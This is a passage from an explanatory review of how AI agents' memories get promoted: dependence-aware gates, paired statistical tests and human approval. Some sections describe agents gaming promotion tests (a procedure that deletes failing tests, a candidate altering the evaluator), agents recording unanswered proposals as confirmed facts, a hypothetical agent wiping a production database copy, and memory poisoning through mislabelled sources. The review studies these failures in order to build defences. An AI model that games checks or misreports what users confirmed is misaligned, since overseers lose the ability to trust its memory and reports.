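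Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory Majority*, use a graded measure instead. Their system estimates how strongly each memory draws on each underlying piece of evidence, and it treats recorded provenance as a hint, because two memories from one source can repeat each other on one question and complement each other on another. For each piece of evidence it keeps only the strongest link from any memory, so extra copies add nothing. If *p*ⱼ is evidence *j*'s share of the total, the effective number of independent sources is

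*N* = (Σ *p*ⱼ^*α*)^(1/(1−*α*))

where *α* sets how much the dominant evidence counts. Five pure copies give *N* = 1, and five copies plus one unrelated report give *N* = 2. Lin and colleagues apply this when an agent retrieves memories, but a promotion gate could use the same count.

### Scope, counterevidence and the whole claim

Good evidence for a narrow claim doesn't justify storing a broad one. The container lesson was true of one repository, and only while the team kept its old database, so a careful record would state both limits. *MemTX* (2026) proposes a protocol for agent memory in which each record has fields for its source, who may share it, when it is valid and which records it derives from. A record starts as a raw observation and must pass through tentative and validated stages before the system commits it as a belief. A further stage marks it as safe to act on.

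Models easily drop such limits when they condense text. In a case from *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro turned a third party's report into the unqualified statement that the user's home city is Asterhaven. It kept the words "a third-party report says" only under a prompt designed to preserve sources. This supports the rule in Tao and colleagues' annotation instructions that an assistant's paraphrase alone never proves that something is stable.

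A memory can also be unsupported as a whole even when each of its parts is supported. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, of the job, and of the link between them. *Memory Is a Derivation* applied this standard to 400 real memory writes. Of the memories that looked unsupported from their own citations, nearly 60% had support elsewhere in the earlier conversation. About a fifth of all the writes remained unsupported after this wider search, and the verifier models admitted 59–89% of those. A gate that checks only the attached citations will therefore reject good memories, but one that also checks the wider history won't reliably catch the bad ones.

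The five agents would have needed counterevidence, such as the database change in the repository's history or the record of any session that ran the tests without the container, which would show them passing. Nobody would cite either in support of a note that says the tests need the container, so the gate has to include a search for them.

### GovMem: four steps and three decisions

GovMem, a gate that Yijiashun Qi, Xiang Xu and Yuxuan Li described in 2026, combines these requirements in four steps:

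1. Estimate how much support the candidate has after discounting reports that depend on one another.
2. Search for counterevidence.
3. Assign a scope, such as one project.
4. Promote the candidate, reject it or mark it as needing review.

For the container notes, the first step would reduce five reports to roughly one, and the second might reveal the database change. Even if it didn't, one report from an old page would justify review rather than promotion.

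Qi, Xu and Li count a promotion as safe only if the human label for the candidate is "promote", so promoting something that should have gone to review is an error even if the claim is true. In one of their examples, several reviewers working from the same prompt identified the same obstacle in a project. The correct decision was review, because the shared prompt could explain the agreement. GovMem sent the claim to review, while a simpler rule based on source and scope promoted it.

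In a synthetic test, GovMem reduced the false-promotion rate from 59.7% to 4.0% while keeping recall at 96.0%. The researchers acknowledge that the test data matched the signals GovMem was designed to use, so this is close to a best case.

People also labeled 120 candidates from 79 recorded agent runs and project reports. GovMem promoted 31 of these, one of them wrongly, for a false-promotion rate of 3.2%, compared with 37.1% for the source-and-scope rule. But GovMem directly promoted only 44.8% of the good candidates. It sent 83 of the 120 (69.2%) to a person for review and rejected the other six.

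A breakdown of 83 labelled candidates by type of support helps explain the caution. GovMem sent to review all 22 candidates whose support was copied, of low trust, from a shared prompt or of unknown origin. A baseline that ignored dependence was wrong every time it promoted a candidate from these groups. But GovMem also sent to review 25 of the 46 candidates with independent support, which accounted for much of its review burden.

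The researchers held back 35 of the 120 candidates for a final check, and on these the false-promotion rate was 11.1%, or one error in nine promotions. The 95% interval for that rate (Wilson's method) runs from about 2% to 43%, compared with about 1% to 16% for one error in 31. The data therefore don't rule out a gate that is wrong in one of every three promotions on new material.

A much simpler rule, which sends every candidate with correlated support to a person, did better overall. It promoted 61 candidates and got two wrong, a false-promotion rate of 3.3%, with a recall of 88.1% and a review burden of 49.2%. Its error rate was almost the same as GovMem's, but it promoted nearly twice as many good memories and gave reviewers 24 fewer candidates to read. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, had a false-promotion rate of 9.7% and a review burden of 37.5%, which might suit an operator with few reviewers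 and memories that are easy to remove.

Qi, Xu and Li accept that GovMem doesn't beat the simple rule. Their results are decent evidence for taking dependence into account, but they don't show that GovMem's more elaborate estimate is worth the added complexity. The candidates were also unusual because they came from the researchers' own project, and some were claims about research evidence, such as whether synthetic results were sufficient, which are very different from lessons about test databases.

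### The 133 coding-agent candidates

The researchers then used runs from two open-source coding agents outside their project, SWE-agent and OpenHands. After filtering out obvious boilerplate, they had 361 candidates and chose 133 for human review: all 11 that had passed a verification check, 72 suspicious ones that GovMem's rule had promoted, and 50 borderline cases.

| Group | Candidates | Promote | Review | Reject |
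|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the verification check | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Promoted by GovMem's rule | 72 | 0 | 17 | 55 |
| Borderline | 50 | 0 | 2 | 48 |
| Total | 133 | 0 | 19 | 114 |

The reviewers judged none of the 133 safe to promote automatically. Many of the apparent verifications were standard output from pytest, a tool that runs Python tests. A log that ends with "12 passed" shows that twelve tests passed, but not whether they needed the container. Other candidates turned a list of files into a general procedure, or described what the agent had tried on one issue, which wouldn't help with the next. Some recorded failed edits and guesses about a bug as established facts about the project.

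The researchers picked these candidates as hard cases, so the result does not show that coding agents never produce lessons worth keeping, and it can't be used to estimate how often they do. The result still matters because the preliminary labelling had found only 11 of the 361 candidates in the pool worth promoting, and the reviewers rejected those same 11.

The two reviewers agreed on only 58.6% of the labels before they settled their differences. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

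*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer had kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.208, about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This implies that chance would have produced about 48% agreement.

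That is low for labels that serve as the correct answers. If one reviewer chose "reject" and another chose "review", the finding of no safe promotions still holds, but a disagreement over "promote" would matter more. The low agreement also suggests that reviewers need clearer criteria before anyone can measure a gate's error rate precisely, since two reviewers with the same instructions could arrive at quite different rates for the same gate.

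The paper is a preprint, though a later study lists it as a workshop paper. Its authors prepared 35 tasks to test whether false memories would change an agent's later judgements, but hadn't run them. Their results therefore cover what gets into memory but not how much damage it does there.

### A later test with known sources

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured that damage in simulated teams. Six agents spent six rounds reading documents and proposing claims for a shared memory, and a gate decided which claims to admit. The facts were fictional, so the researchers knew which claims were true and which documents copied others. At the end, the model that ran the agents answered a question in a separate role, using only the shared memory. The study ran its eight main gates with four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B,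 Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. It ran two more gates, which were better at recognising copies, with only Qwen and Claude Opus 5.

In the worst case, where the memory held one false claim and no competing true one, the answering model repeated the false claim in 97–99% of 553 tests. When the memory also held a true claim, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and both answers in another 29%. This result and a test of majority voting over cited sources both support the search for counterevidence. With Qwen, the vote admitted every false candidate because the candidates cited supporting evidence and left out the contradictions.

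The researchers also rebuilt the simple rule that had outperformed GovMem by sending correlated candidates to review. It did much worse here, admitting 12–33% of the false candidates but only 5–13% of the true ones, depending on the model. With Qwen, 19 of the rule's 29 promotions were false, a false-promotion rate of 66% compared with 3.3% in the original study. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the benchmark's designers chose how many false claims to include and how to disguise them.

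Part of the problem was that the rebuilt rule recognised copies by their wording, so it blocked every word-for-word copy but missed most rewordings. The next table separates copy detection from the question of truth. In each test an agent received a claim and a second source. The cells give the share of tests in which the gate promoted the claim, first when it was false and then when it was true. The independence vote, which requires two sources after merging near-duplicates, made the same decisions as the rebuilt rule with three of the four models.

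| Gate | Word-for-word copy (false / true) | Reworded copy (false / true) | Independent second source (false / true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence vote | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Model as judge | 55% / 50% | 57% / 55% | 80% / 93% |
| Source-type gate | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% |
| Independence vote with perfect knowledge of copying | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |

Merging claims with the same meaning, rather than similar wording, cut promotions of reworded false claims to 10%. But detecting copies does little against false claims that have an independent second source. Even a gate with exact information about who had copied whom promoted 95% of them (last row). By Bayes' rule, a second report raises the odds that a claim is true only if such reports are more common for true claims than for false ones, and two sources can be independent without either being reliable.

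The source-type gate does use a sign of reliability, promoting a claim only if a recent, authoritative document supports it and nothing contradicts it. Of the gates in the study, it had the best balance between avoiding false answers and giving true ones. The answering model repeated a false claim in 6–9% of cases and gave the true answer in 58–65% of the cases that had one. But when the researchers labelled a reworded false copy as an official register document, the model repeated the false claim in 70% of cases. The gate therefore depends on correct labels, and an attacker might also influence whatever assigns them.

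One result slightly weakens the case against repetition. Li, Wang and colleagues let every claim into memory but stopped the agents from reading the shared store. With Claude Opus 5, the number of proposed claims fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run, so most of the earlier proposals came after agents had read each other's claims. Yet the total number of false claims in memory fell only from 28 to 27. The false claims came from the documents, and repetition mainly made them look better supported. That would matter more for a gate that counts support, but the researchers did not test such a gate with reading blocked.

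The study's cases are fictional, each cell of the table rests on ten tests per model, and not every model ran every case. It shows how gates fail, but not how often they would fail in a company's repository. Its human labels are more reliable than those for the 133 candidates, though. Two people who judged whether a sentence asserted a given claim reached a kappa of 0.935. That judgment seems to be far easier than deciding whether an agent should remember the sentence.

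Any gate of this kind needs a reliable record of where claims came from, and agents can't be counted on to supply one. The researchers told the agents to declare any shared memory that a claim rested on. Llama's agents mostly restated false claims without citing anything, and Qwen's declared no shared memory for any of their 78 candidates in the main scenarios. Software could log what an agent read before writing a note, which would at least show what the note might depend on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing in agents, describes memory provenance as underdeveloped and recommends recording each item's source, time of writing, later updates and conflicts with newer evidence.

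Even with a perfect record, a gate that requires two independent sources will reject many true lessons, because an agent often learns something in a single session. The container lesson came from a single session, when it was still true. The agent can easily get more evidence for a lesson like this by stopping the container and running the tests again.

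## Promotion by test: does the lesson improve later work?

On another view of promotion, every important lesson should go through a small experiment, like stopping the container and running the tests again. The gate compares the agent's work with and without the lesson, and promotes the lesson only if it improves the work. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, likens this to continuous integration, in which software teams run automatic tests on each change before merging it. The review recommends testing each new skill on held-out tasks, meaning tasks not used to write the skill, before adding the skill to a library.

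The argument applies most to procedures. A fact is worth keeping roughly to the extent that it is correct, but *AdMem* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) points out that advice about how to act is worth keeping only if following it helps, and nobody can observe that when the agent writes it down. A procedure that is accurate in every line can still do harm if the agent uses it for the wrong task or follows ten steps where two would do.

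### Procedures that make an agent worse

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured this on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and agent software. They ran every task with and without procedures that people had prepared in advance, and the procedures raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of the combinations, the agent also wrote its own procedures and then solved the task with only those. It did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no procedures at all. Some agents never found the files they had written, some spent effort on writing that the task needed, and some followed instructions that were confidently wrong. (These agents wrote their procedures before attempting the task. An agent that writes one after a successful run has more to go on.)

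Wang, Lu and colleagues tested lessons that an agent collects from experience by running three agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, through 707 tasks that included household chores in a simulated home, web shopping and planning puzzles. An agent with no memory between tasks solved 388. An agent with Agent Workflow Memory, which turns successful runs into reusable workflows, solved only 312 and did worse in seven of the eight task families. The exception was the planning puzzles, which share a common set of actions; it solved 26 of 60, compared with 20 for the agent without memory. Agent Workflow Memory stored wrong workflows the same way as right ones and had no way to remove them, so one bad generalisation could affect the rest of the run.

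This result comes from one run per agent on one model, and the harm isn't universal. In *MemGuard*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of workflow memory with four models on four other benchmarks, and it beat having no memory in 15 of the 16 combinations, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. So the same method of collecting lessons can help one agent and hurt another. The best reason to run a test is that reading the lessons won't reliably show which will happen.

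### A paired test on 200 tasks

A gate of this kind has five steps:

1. Draft the procedure and freeze it. Any later edit makes it a new candidate.
2. Run each held-out task twice from the same starting point, once with the agent's current memory and once with the procedure added.
3. Require a gain that chance is unlikely to explain.
4. Require no loss on a separate safety set, made up of tasks in which the agent must avoid a particular harm.
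5. Promote the procedure, and keep the test results with it.

In the second step, the agent should have to find the procedure as it would in ordinary use. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that pass rates dropped substantially as agents went from being told to load the right skills to having to pick them out from among others. A test that forces the agent to load the procedure can therefore overstate the procedure's benefit.

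Suppose the candidate is the general lesson to check for a missing service when every test fails with a connection error, and the operator has 200 held-out tasks.

| | Solved with the procedure | Failed with the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without it | 92 | 8 |
| Failed without it | 20 | 80 |

With the procedure, the agent solves 20 tasks it otherwise fails and fails 8 it otherwise solves, a net gain of 12 tasks in 200, or 6 percentage points. The other 172 tasks have the same result with or without the procedure, so they don't affect the gain. *AgentDevel* (2026) also bases its promotion decision mainly on tasks that change from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

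With *w* newly solved tasks, *l* newly failed tasks and *n* tasks in all, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is

SE = √(*w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here the standard error is √27.28 / 200, or about 2.6 points. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the gain minus 1.645 standard errors, or about 6 − 4.3 = 1.7 points. This is above zero, so the procedure passes the third step. An exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the procedure made no difference, each of the 28 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and 20 or more would go in its favour only about 1.8% of the time.

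This result depends on pairing the tasks. If the operator had run 200 tasks without the procedure and a different 200 with it, and counted 100 and 112 successes, the standard error would be about 5 points and the lower bound about −2.2. The same gain would then fail the test, because one group might have drawn easier tasks.

Suppose that 30 of the 200 tasks also belong to the safety set, and that one of them is among the eight new failures. In that task the settings point at a copy of the production database, and the agent should notice and stop. With the procedure in its memory, it starts the service, runs the tests and wipes the copy. The failure lowers the average by only half a point, so the procedure still passes the third step comfortably. The gate should block the procedure anyway, because no number of extra passing jobs makes up for a wiped database. Agents vary from run to run, so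 the operator should repeat the task a few times with and without the procedure to check whether it caused the failure.

A clean safety result is also fairly weak evidence. If the agent fails none of 30 safety tasks, and those tasks are a fair sample, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

### Lower bounds and proofs

The third step uses the lower bound instead of the gain itself, an idea from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to choose its actions. In 2015 Thomas and colleagues introduced high-confidence policy improvement. A developer chooses an acceptable chance of error, and the method adopts a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) only if the policy's performance is good enough at the corresponding confidence level. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) list this method among the foundations of their gate and note that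 it already covered repeated updates.

The strictest version is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. This program may rewrite itself only after proving that the change is more useful than continuing as before, including continuing to search for proofs. Nobody has a practical way to produce such a proof for a language model and a folder of procedures. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a much weaker guarantee that an operator can obtain, a statistical certificate that covers one declared measure of performance and carries a known chance of error.

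### Five useless lessons in every hundred

If a gate with a 5% false-positive rate tests 100 candidates that make no difference, about 5 will pass by chance. These errors make up a larger share of promotions when useful candidates are rare.

Many self-improving agents follow a looser rule and keep any change that raises the score on a small, fixed set of tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. In its experiments, small models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters solved school arithmetic problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. Edits were accepted or rejected based on the same 40 problems, then audited on 120 fresh ones. When no large improvement was available, each run adopted 13 to 21 edits, of which 72–100% didn't help on the audit problems, and the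 smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

PACE replaces the rule with a bet. The stake starts at 1, and PACE multiplies it by 1.5 for each problem that only the new version solves and by 0.5 for each problem that only the old version solves. PACE adopts the edit when the stake reaches 20. If the edit brings no improvement, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often someone checks, so the test can stop as soon as the stake gets there. When the researcher planted one real improvement among noisy edits, PACE adopted only that one, while 30–42% of the edits that the looser rule adopted were false.

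Being able to stop at any time makes the test harder to pass. In the 200-task example, 20 wins and 8 losses take the stake to 1.5²⁰ × 0.5⁸, or about 13, which is below the required 20. The lesson would pass only if the stake had reached 20 at some earlier point, as it would if the first eight flips had all been wins.

PACE's 5% applies to each candidate separately, so it leaves the problem of the 100 useless lessons in place. Wu and colleagues instead set a budget for the whole series, so that the chance of ever adopting a useless change stays below, say, 5%. One of their schedules gives candidate number *k* an error rate of

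*α*ₖ = 0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1))

The threshold is 2.5% for the first candidate, about 0.8% for the second and less than 0.05% for the tenth. The example procedure, at 1.8%, would pass if it were tested first but fail if it were tested second. Promoting anything would soon become very hard for an agent that learns every day, and most operators don't need a guarantee that they will never make a mistake.

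*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) controls the expected share of bad changes among those adopted, which is close to the false-promotion rate. Because the limit applies to a share, each accepted change allows a less strict test later. If a 5% limit is split equally over 20 rounds, the first candidate is tested at an error rate of 0.25%. After nine acceptances, the rate is 2.5%. The paper's gate, TRUST, also adjusts the split using a language model's judgment of how promising each candidate looks. On two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two models, 45.59% of the changes accepted by the looser rule brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the gates compared, 24.84 points.

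ZayxShawn had found a correction across rounds unnecessary, because the version in those experiments was so cautious that it sometimes missed the one real improvement. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a better correction can avoid this flaw. Their guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing test tasks inflates scores, which someone has to set. TRUST can also allow a small loss on each change to make acceptance easier. With an allowance of one point, ten accepted changes could lower the agent's score by nearly ten points without any of them counting as an error.

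### Tested and untested libraries

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, wrote small programs, ran them in the game, and added a program to its skill library once a second model judged that it had achieved its task. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) places Voyager among the systems that run a new skill before admitting it. Such a check shows that a program worked once. It doesn't compare later work with and without the program, so it can't detect a skill that achieves its own task but makes later work worse.

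*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of tested and untested libraries. Its agent has to find the right entries in simulated patient records and submit orders in the right format. After each batch of 48 tasks, a model groups the failures by cause and drafts up to four edits, each adding, changing or removing one skill. GRASP tries every edit on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half passed. It also reruns the current library on those tasks, since results vary between runs.

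Let *F* be the number of old failures that the agent now solves and *R* the number of old successes that it now fails, with *F*₀ and *R*₀ for the current library. GRASP accepts an edit only if

(*F* − *F*₀) − (*R* − *R*₀) > 0 and *R* ≤ *R*₀

If the current library solves 3 of the old failures and fails 2 of the old successes, an edit that solves 7 and fails 2 scores 4 and is eligible. An edit that solves 9 and fails 3 scores 5, but GRASP rejects it because of the extra failure. GRASP applies the eligible edit with the highest score.

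The researchers then switched the gate off, so the agent applied every edit. The table gives accuracy on separate test tasks with the model gpt-oss-120b, which scored 40.6% with no skills.

| | One edit drafted per batch | Up to four edits drafted per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Untested library | 40.1% | 63.5% |
| Tested library | 73.4% | 88.8% |

Writing skills with one untested edit per batch brought no improvement. The test added 25 to 33 points, although the 73.4% result had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. The extra computing doesn't explain the difference. When GRASP ran all the trials but ignored the scores and picked an edit at random, accuracy was 67.2%.

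GRASP doesn't use a lower bound, so a net gain of one task in 36 is enough to pass, which is far too loose by ZayxShawn's standards. It worked anyway, probably because the useful skills made a large difference in an environment with strict, recurring rules. However, its second condition wouldn't be enough for a safety set, because it limits the number of new failures regardless of which tasks fail. A skill that caused a dangerous failure could still pass if another task recovered.

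Moll and colleagues also added their gate to five other methods of collecting lessons. With one proposal at a time, all five improved on familiar kinds of task, by 1.6 to 15.0 points, but none improved on new kinds. They credit GRASP's own gains on new kinds of task to its small library, which the agent can edit and prune. A simpler explanation is that a test favors lessons that help with the kinds of task it includes, and a long list of additions can pass by covering one familiar case after another.

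### Keeping the result, and testing through use

When a task ends, MemGuard, a system described by Wang, Dong and colleagues, uses a language model to grade the run on whether it completed the task, fits the evidence, executed validly and would generalise. A lesson becomes active only if the combined grade is at least 0.70 out of 1 and the model's confidence is at least 0.60. MemGuard holds uncertain lessons as provisional and stores lessons from failures as warnings. It attaches the grades to each memory and later uses them to rank search results, settle conflicts and archive weak entries.

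To test whether this helps, the researchers built a control that applied the grades once, at admission, and then discarded them. They also compared MemGuard with ReasoningBank, an earlier system that draws general strategies from past runs. The table gives average success rates in per cent over five runs with Qwen-3.5-Plus on command-line, programming and web tasks. For Mind2Web, the rate is the share of steps that succeeded.

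| Memory | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 42.3 |
| ReasoningBank | 64.6 | 80.1 | 50.5 | 46.2 |
| Grades used once | 64.8 | 81.9 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| MemGuard | 67.4 | 83.6 | 58.4 | 51.8 |

MemGuard beat the control in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The grader's false-positive rate was 9.3% when measured against official outcomes it never saw. The stored grades help contain such errors. The researchers traced 60 wrong approvals, and later checks stopped 38 of them before the lessons became active.

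But MemGuard grades the run that produced a lesson and doesn't test the lesson on other tasks. The five agents that started an unnecessary container all finished their jobs, so MemGuard would probably have graded their runs well and stored the false lesson with a high score.

AdMem scores lessons by their later use. Before each action, the agent predicts the outcome, and a second instance of the model then marks whether the prediction was correct. The mark raises or lowers the usefulness score of every procedural entry retrieved for that action. AdMem retrieves low-scoring entries less often and eventually drops those it rarely retrieves. AdMem solved 441 of the 707 tasks, compared with 388 for no memory and 312 for the workflow memory.

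The scores alone don't explain AdMem's results. With scored memory but without AdMem's planning tools, the agent solved 4 of 20 text-adventure tasks on the first pass, while the agent with no memory solved 8. Testing entries through use is also slow. A new entry starts with the highest possible score, and AdMem can't drop it for rare retrieval until it has been in the store for 500 rounds of retrieval. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, warns that gates of this kind are realistic and require few resources but may let in harmful skills before enough evidence accumulates. That risk may be acceptable for a tip about where to look for a file, but a bad script could wipe the wrong database the first time it runs.

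### Learning to pass the test

With any such gate, an agent may get better at the test without improving at later work. Researchers anticipated this problem long before language-model agents existed. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) cites work from 2011 that described self-modifying agents gaming their own rewards.

A lesson can game the test without anyone intending to cheat. If the gate reports which tasks failed, the next draft will tend to address those tasks, and after enough rounds the held-out set has in effect become training data. A procedure can also contain the answers. Li and colleagues reject any skill in SkillsBench that includes a task's file names, special numbers, expected outputs or solution commands, and a promotion gate could run the same scan. Finally, if enough variants of one idea are tested, one will eventually pass by chance. Wu and colleagues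 therefore count every attempt against the error budget, including failed and interrupted ones, and don't allow a restart to reset the count.

An agent with access to the test could change it. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the test data and the budget in a layer that no candidate can alter, and their guarantee assumes that this protection holds. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which builds on their gate, acknowledges that the proposing process may exploit any remaining statistical slack and that the safety of the combined system is unproven.

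Fresh tasks, hidden results and a protected evaluator make gaming much harder, but they can't fix a gate that rewards the wrong thing. If the gate counts a coding job as solved whenever all the tests pass, a procedure that deletes failing tests will score very well. The operator has to anticipate this, for example by adding a safety task that the agent fails if it removes a test.

### When nobody can check the outcome

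Promotion by test assumes that somebody can tell whether a task succeeded. That is often easy for a bug fix, but a strategy memo or a difficult email to a customer may have no right answer to compare against. GRASP's results outside medicine suggest that the gain depends heavily on being able to judge success. It was 28.4 points on household tasks and 20.6 on web shopping, where tasks recur and the software can verify the result, but only 0.9 points, within the noise, on open-ended operating-system tasks.

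A partial solution is to compare results instead of grading them. PACE's test requires only a judgement of which of two results is better, so a person or a model could compare both versions of the memo without knowing which agent had the lesson. AdMem's stated expectations also work without an official score. But both methods depend on judgement rather than fact, and models' judgements are unreliable enough to matter. In a check of 800 of MemGuard's verdicts, the researchers agreed with 83–86%, depending on the model.

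Some lessons can't be judged well by a performance test. Running 200 tasks wouldn't show whether a customer wants invoices in euros, because that depends on what the customer said. A lesson about a rare emergency may never come up in a test set, so it would show no gain even if it were the most valuable line in the file. Evidence about the source is a better basis for promoting both kinds of lesson.

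### The price of testing every note

A paired test on 200 tasks takes 400 runs. The operator can reuse the runs without the lesson for other candidates until the memory changes, but testing 50 candidates would still take about 10,200 runs. Small gains take more tasks to detect. In the example, the gate requires a measured gain of about 4.3 points, so about four times in five it would reject a lesson that truly adds 2 points. Catching such a lesson 80% of the time would take more than 2,000 paired tasks.

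Stopping early reduces the amount of testing. In one of ZayxShawn's comparisons, PACE scored 1,712 problems, while the looser rule scored 2,080. GRASP uses a much smaller test but still makes 411 calls to the agent per batch. Its smaller library offsets part of that later, because the agent has to read the library on every task. GRASP's library averages about 5,600 tokens, while the other memory and skill libraries grew to between 34,000 and 53,000.

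A lesson that passed a test may also stop helping when the agent's setup changes. In SkillsBench, the same procedures added from 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the model and the software around it. Skills that GRASP had tested on one medical benchmark lowered accuracy from 51.5% to 47.2% on another with a different interface. A new model version or a change of tools is therefore a reason to test again. Growth in the memory can also be a reason, since each test covers a lesson only alongside those already stored.

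So testing every note makes no sense, but testing is easier to justify for a procedure that many runs will follow, especially if it contains a script. A single run without the container is enough to test the container lesson. Tests can also save people's time. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) argues that operators who must approve every irreversible action will start approving without reading, and that software should need their approval less often once somebody has verified what a skill does.

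## Promotion by human approval

A test can show that a lesson helps an agent finish more tasks, but not whether the people responsible for the agent want it to work that way. If a coding agent wipes a shared database because of a line in its memory, its owner has to restore the data and explain the loss. The argument for human approval is that the owner bears these consequences and so should approve any permanent change to the agent, much as a lead developer approves changes to shared code. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) similarly argues that people need to see, correct and delete what an agent remembers about them.

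Many agents don't wait for human approval. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, found that the system made most decisions to create or change a memory, with little direct user control. An agent that decides alone can also treat a user's silence as agreement. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memory stores of two personal agents whose users had left some of the agents' proposals unanswered. Of the unanswered proposals that the agents stored, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user.

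Human approval is practical because durable memory is text. A reviewer can compare a proposed line with the line it would replace, which nobody can do with a weight update. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) bases its gate on this comparison, called a diff. The agent's write stays pending and cannot be retrieved by search until a reviewer commits it.

A reviewer who can read a note may still not foresee its effect. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents carried out 20 minor coding operations, such as deleting a stale to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note. The paper then tested whether such notes led agents to skip necessary checks in high-stakes tasks. According to its subtitle, agents "overgeneralize from benign interactions". A reviewer could easily approve one of these notes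 because it accurately records what the user said.

### Gemini CLI's inbox

Gemini CLI's Auto Memory puts a person between the draft and the memory file:

1. When Gemini CLI starts, it looks for earlier sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages.
2. A background agent reads the promising ones. It drafts memory changes as patches, which list the lines to add or remove, and procedures as skill files.
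3. The software checks that the patches are valid, and puts the candidates in an inbox for that project.
4. Gemini CLI tells the user how many candidates are waiting. The user reads each one and applies or discards it.

The user also decides whether a new skill is available in one workspace or everywhere. The background agent can't edit active memory files or propose changes to a project's shared instruction file. The container lesson could reach one developer's private memory through the inbox, but a person would have to add it to the shared file.

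The agent can still save some memories without going through the inbox. In May 2026, Google described a `save_memory` tool that the agent could call to store a single fact. By August, Google instead described the agent editing the memory file directly to keep a user's explicit instruction. That exception is reasonable because the user has already said what to remember, but the agent still interprets the instruction and chooses the wording.

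### Claude's dreams

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreams" in May, and they were still a research preview in November. A dream takes one existing memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions. It copies the store, and a model the developer chose merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds lessons from the sessions. This usually takes a few minutes to a few hours.

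The result is a separate store, which the developer can inspect, then attach to future sessions or discard. The developer can give the dream general instructions, such as focusing on coding style, but Anthropic warns that instructions to change a particular sentence generally have no effect. The developer can instead correct individual entries by editing the new store afterwards.

Approval is optional here. The launch post also describes an option for automatic updates, and a developer's own software could attach the new store as soon as it is ready. That software would need to check the job's status first, because a failed or cancelled dream leaves a partly written store behind.

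Dreams also don't gate the ordinary writes agents make to a store while they work. A later dream may or may not remove a wrong lesson saved this way, though the store's version history records the write. Agents may also add lessons to the old store while the developer is reviewing the new one. Replacing the old store would presumably leave those lessons out, since the dream works from an earlier copy.

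### One item or a whole store

Suppose a reviewer approves "Reset the test database before each run" on Monday and "If the local database is down, use the shared one" on Thursday. Each is reasonable alone, but together they could lead the agent to wipe a database that other people use. A reviewer who sees one candidate at a time can easily miss this. Someone reviewing a whole rewritten store can see both lines and might connect them.

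But a whole store is hard to review for a different reason. If a dream has merged, reworded and reordered 200 entries, most of the changes will be harmless, and the reviewer may not notice that one entry has lost the words "only on the local copy".

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that access to the full text of an agent's memories isn't enough for people to know what it remembers. In the study, 132 people each built parts of two web applications with a coding agent. A group that shared a text file of memories with the agent, and could read or edit all of it, scored 76.2% on a measure of how accurately they judged what the agent remembered. A group with automatic memory and a generated summary scored 87.1%, and a group that reviewed individual proposals in MemoSync scored 93.6%.

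A better approval screen might show each change together with the effect it would have when combined with earlier ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this idea on agents' actions. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer connects it with the earlier step.

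Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
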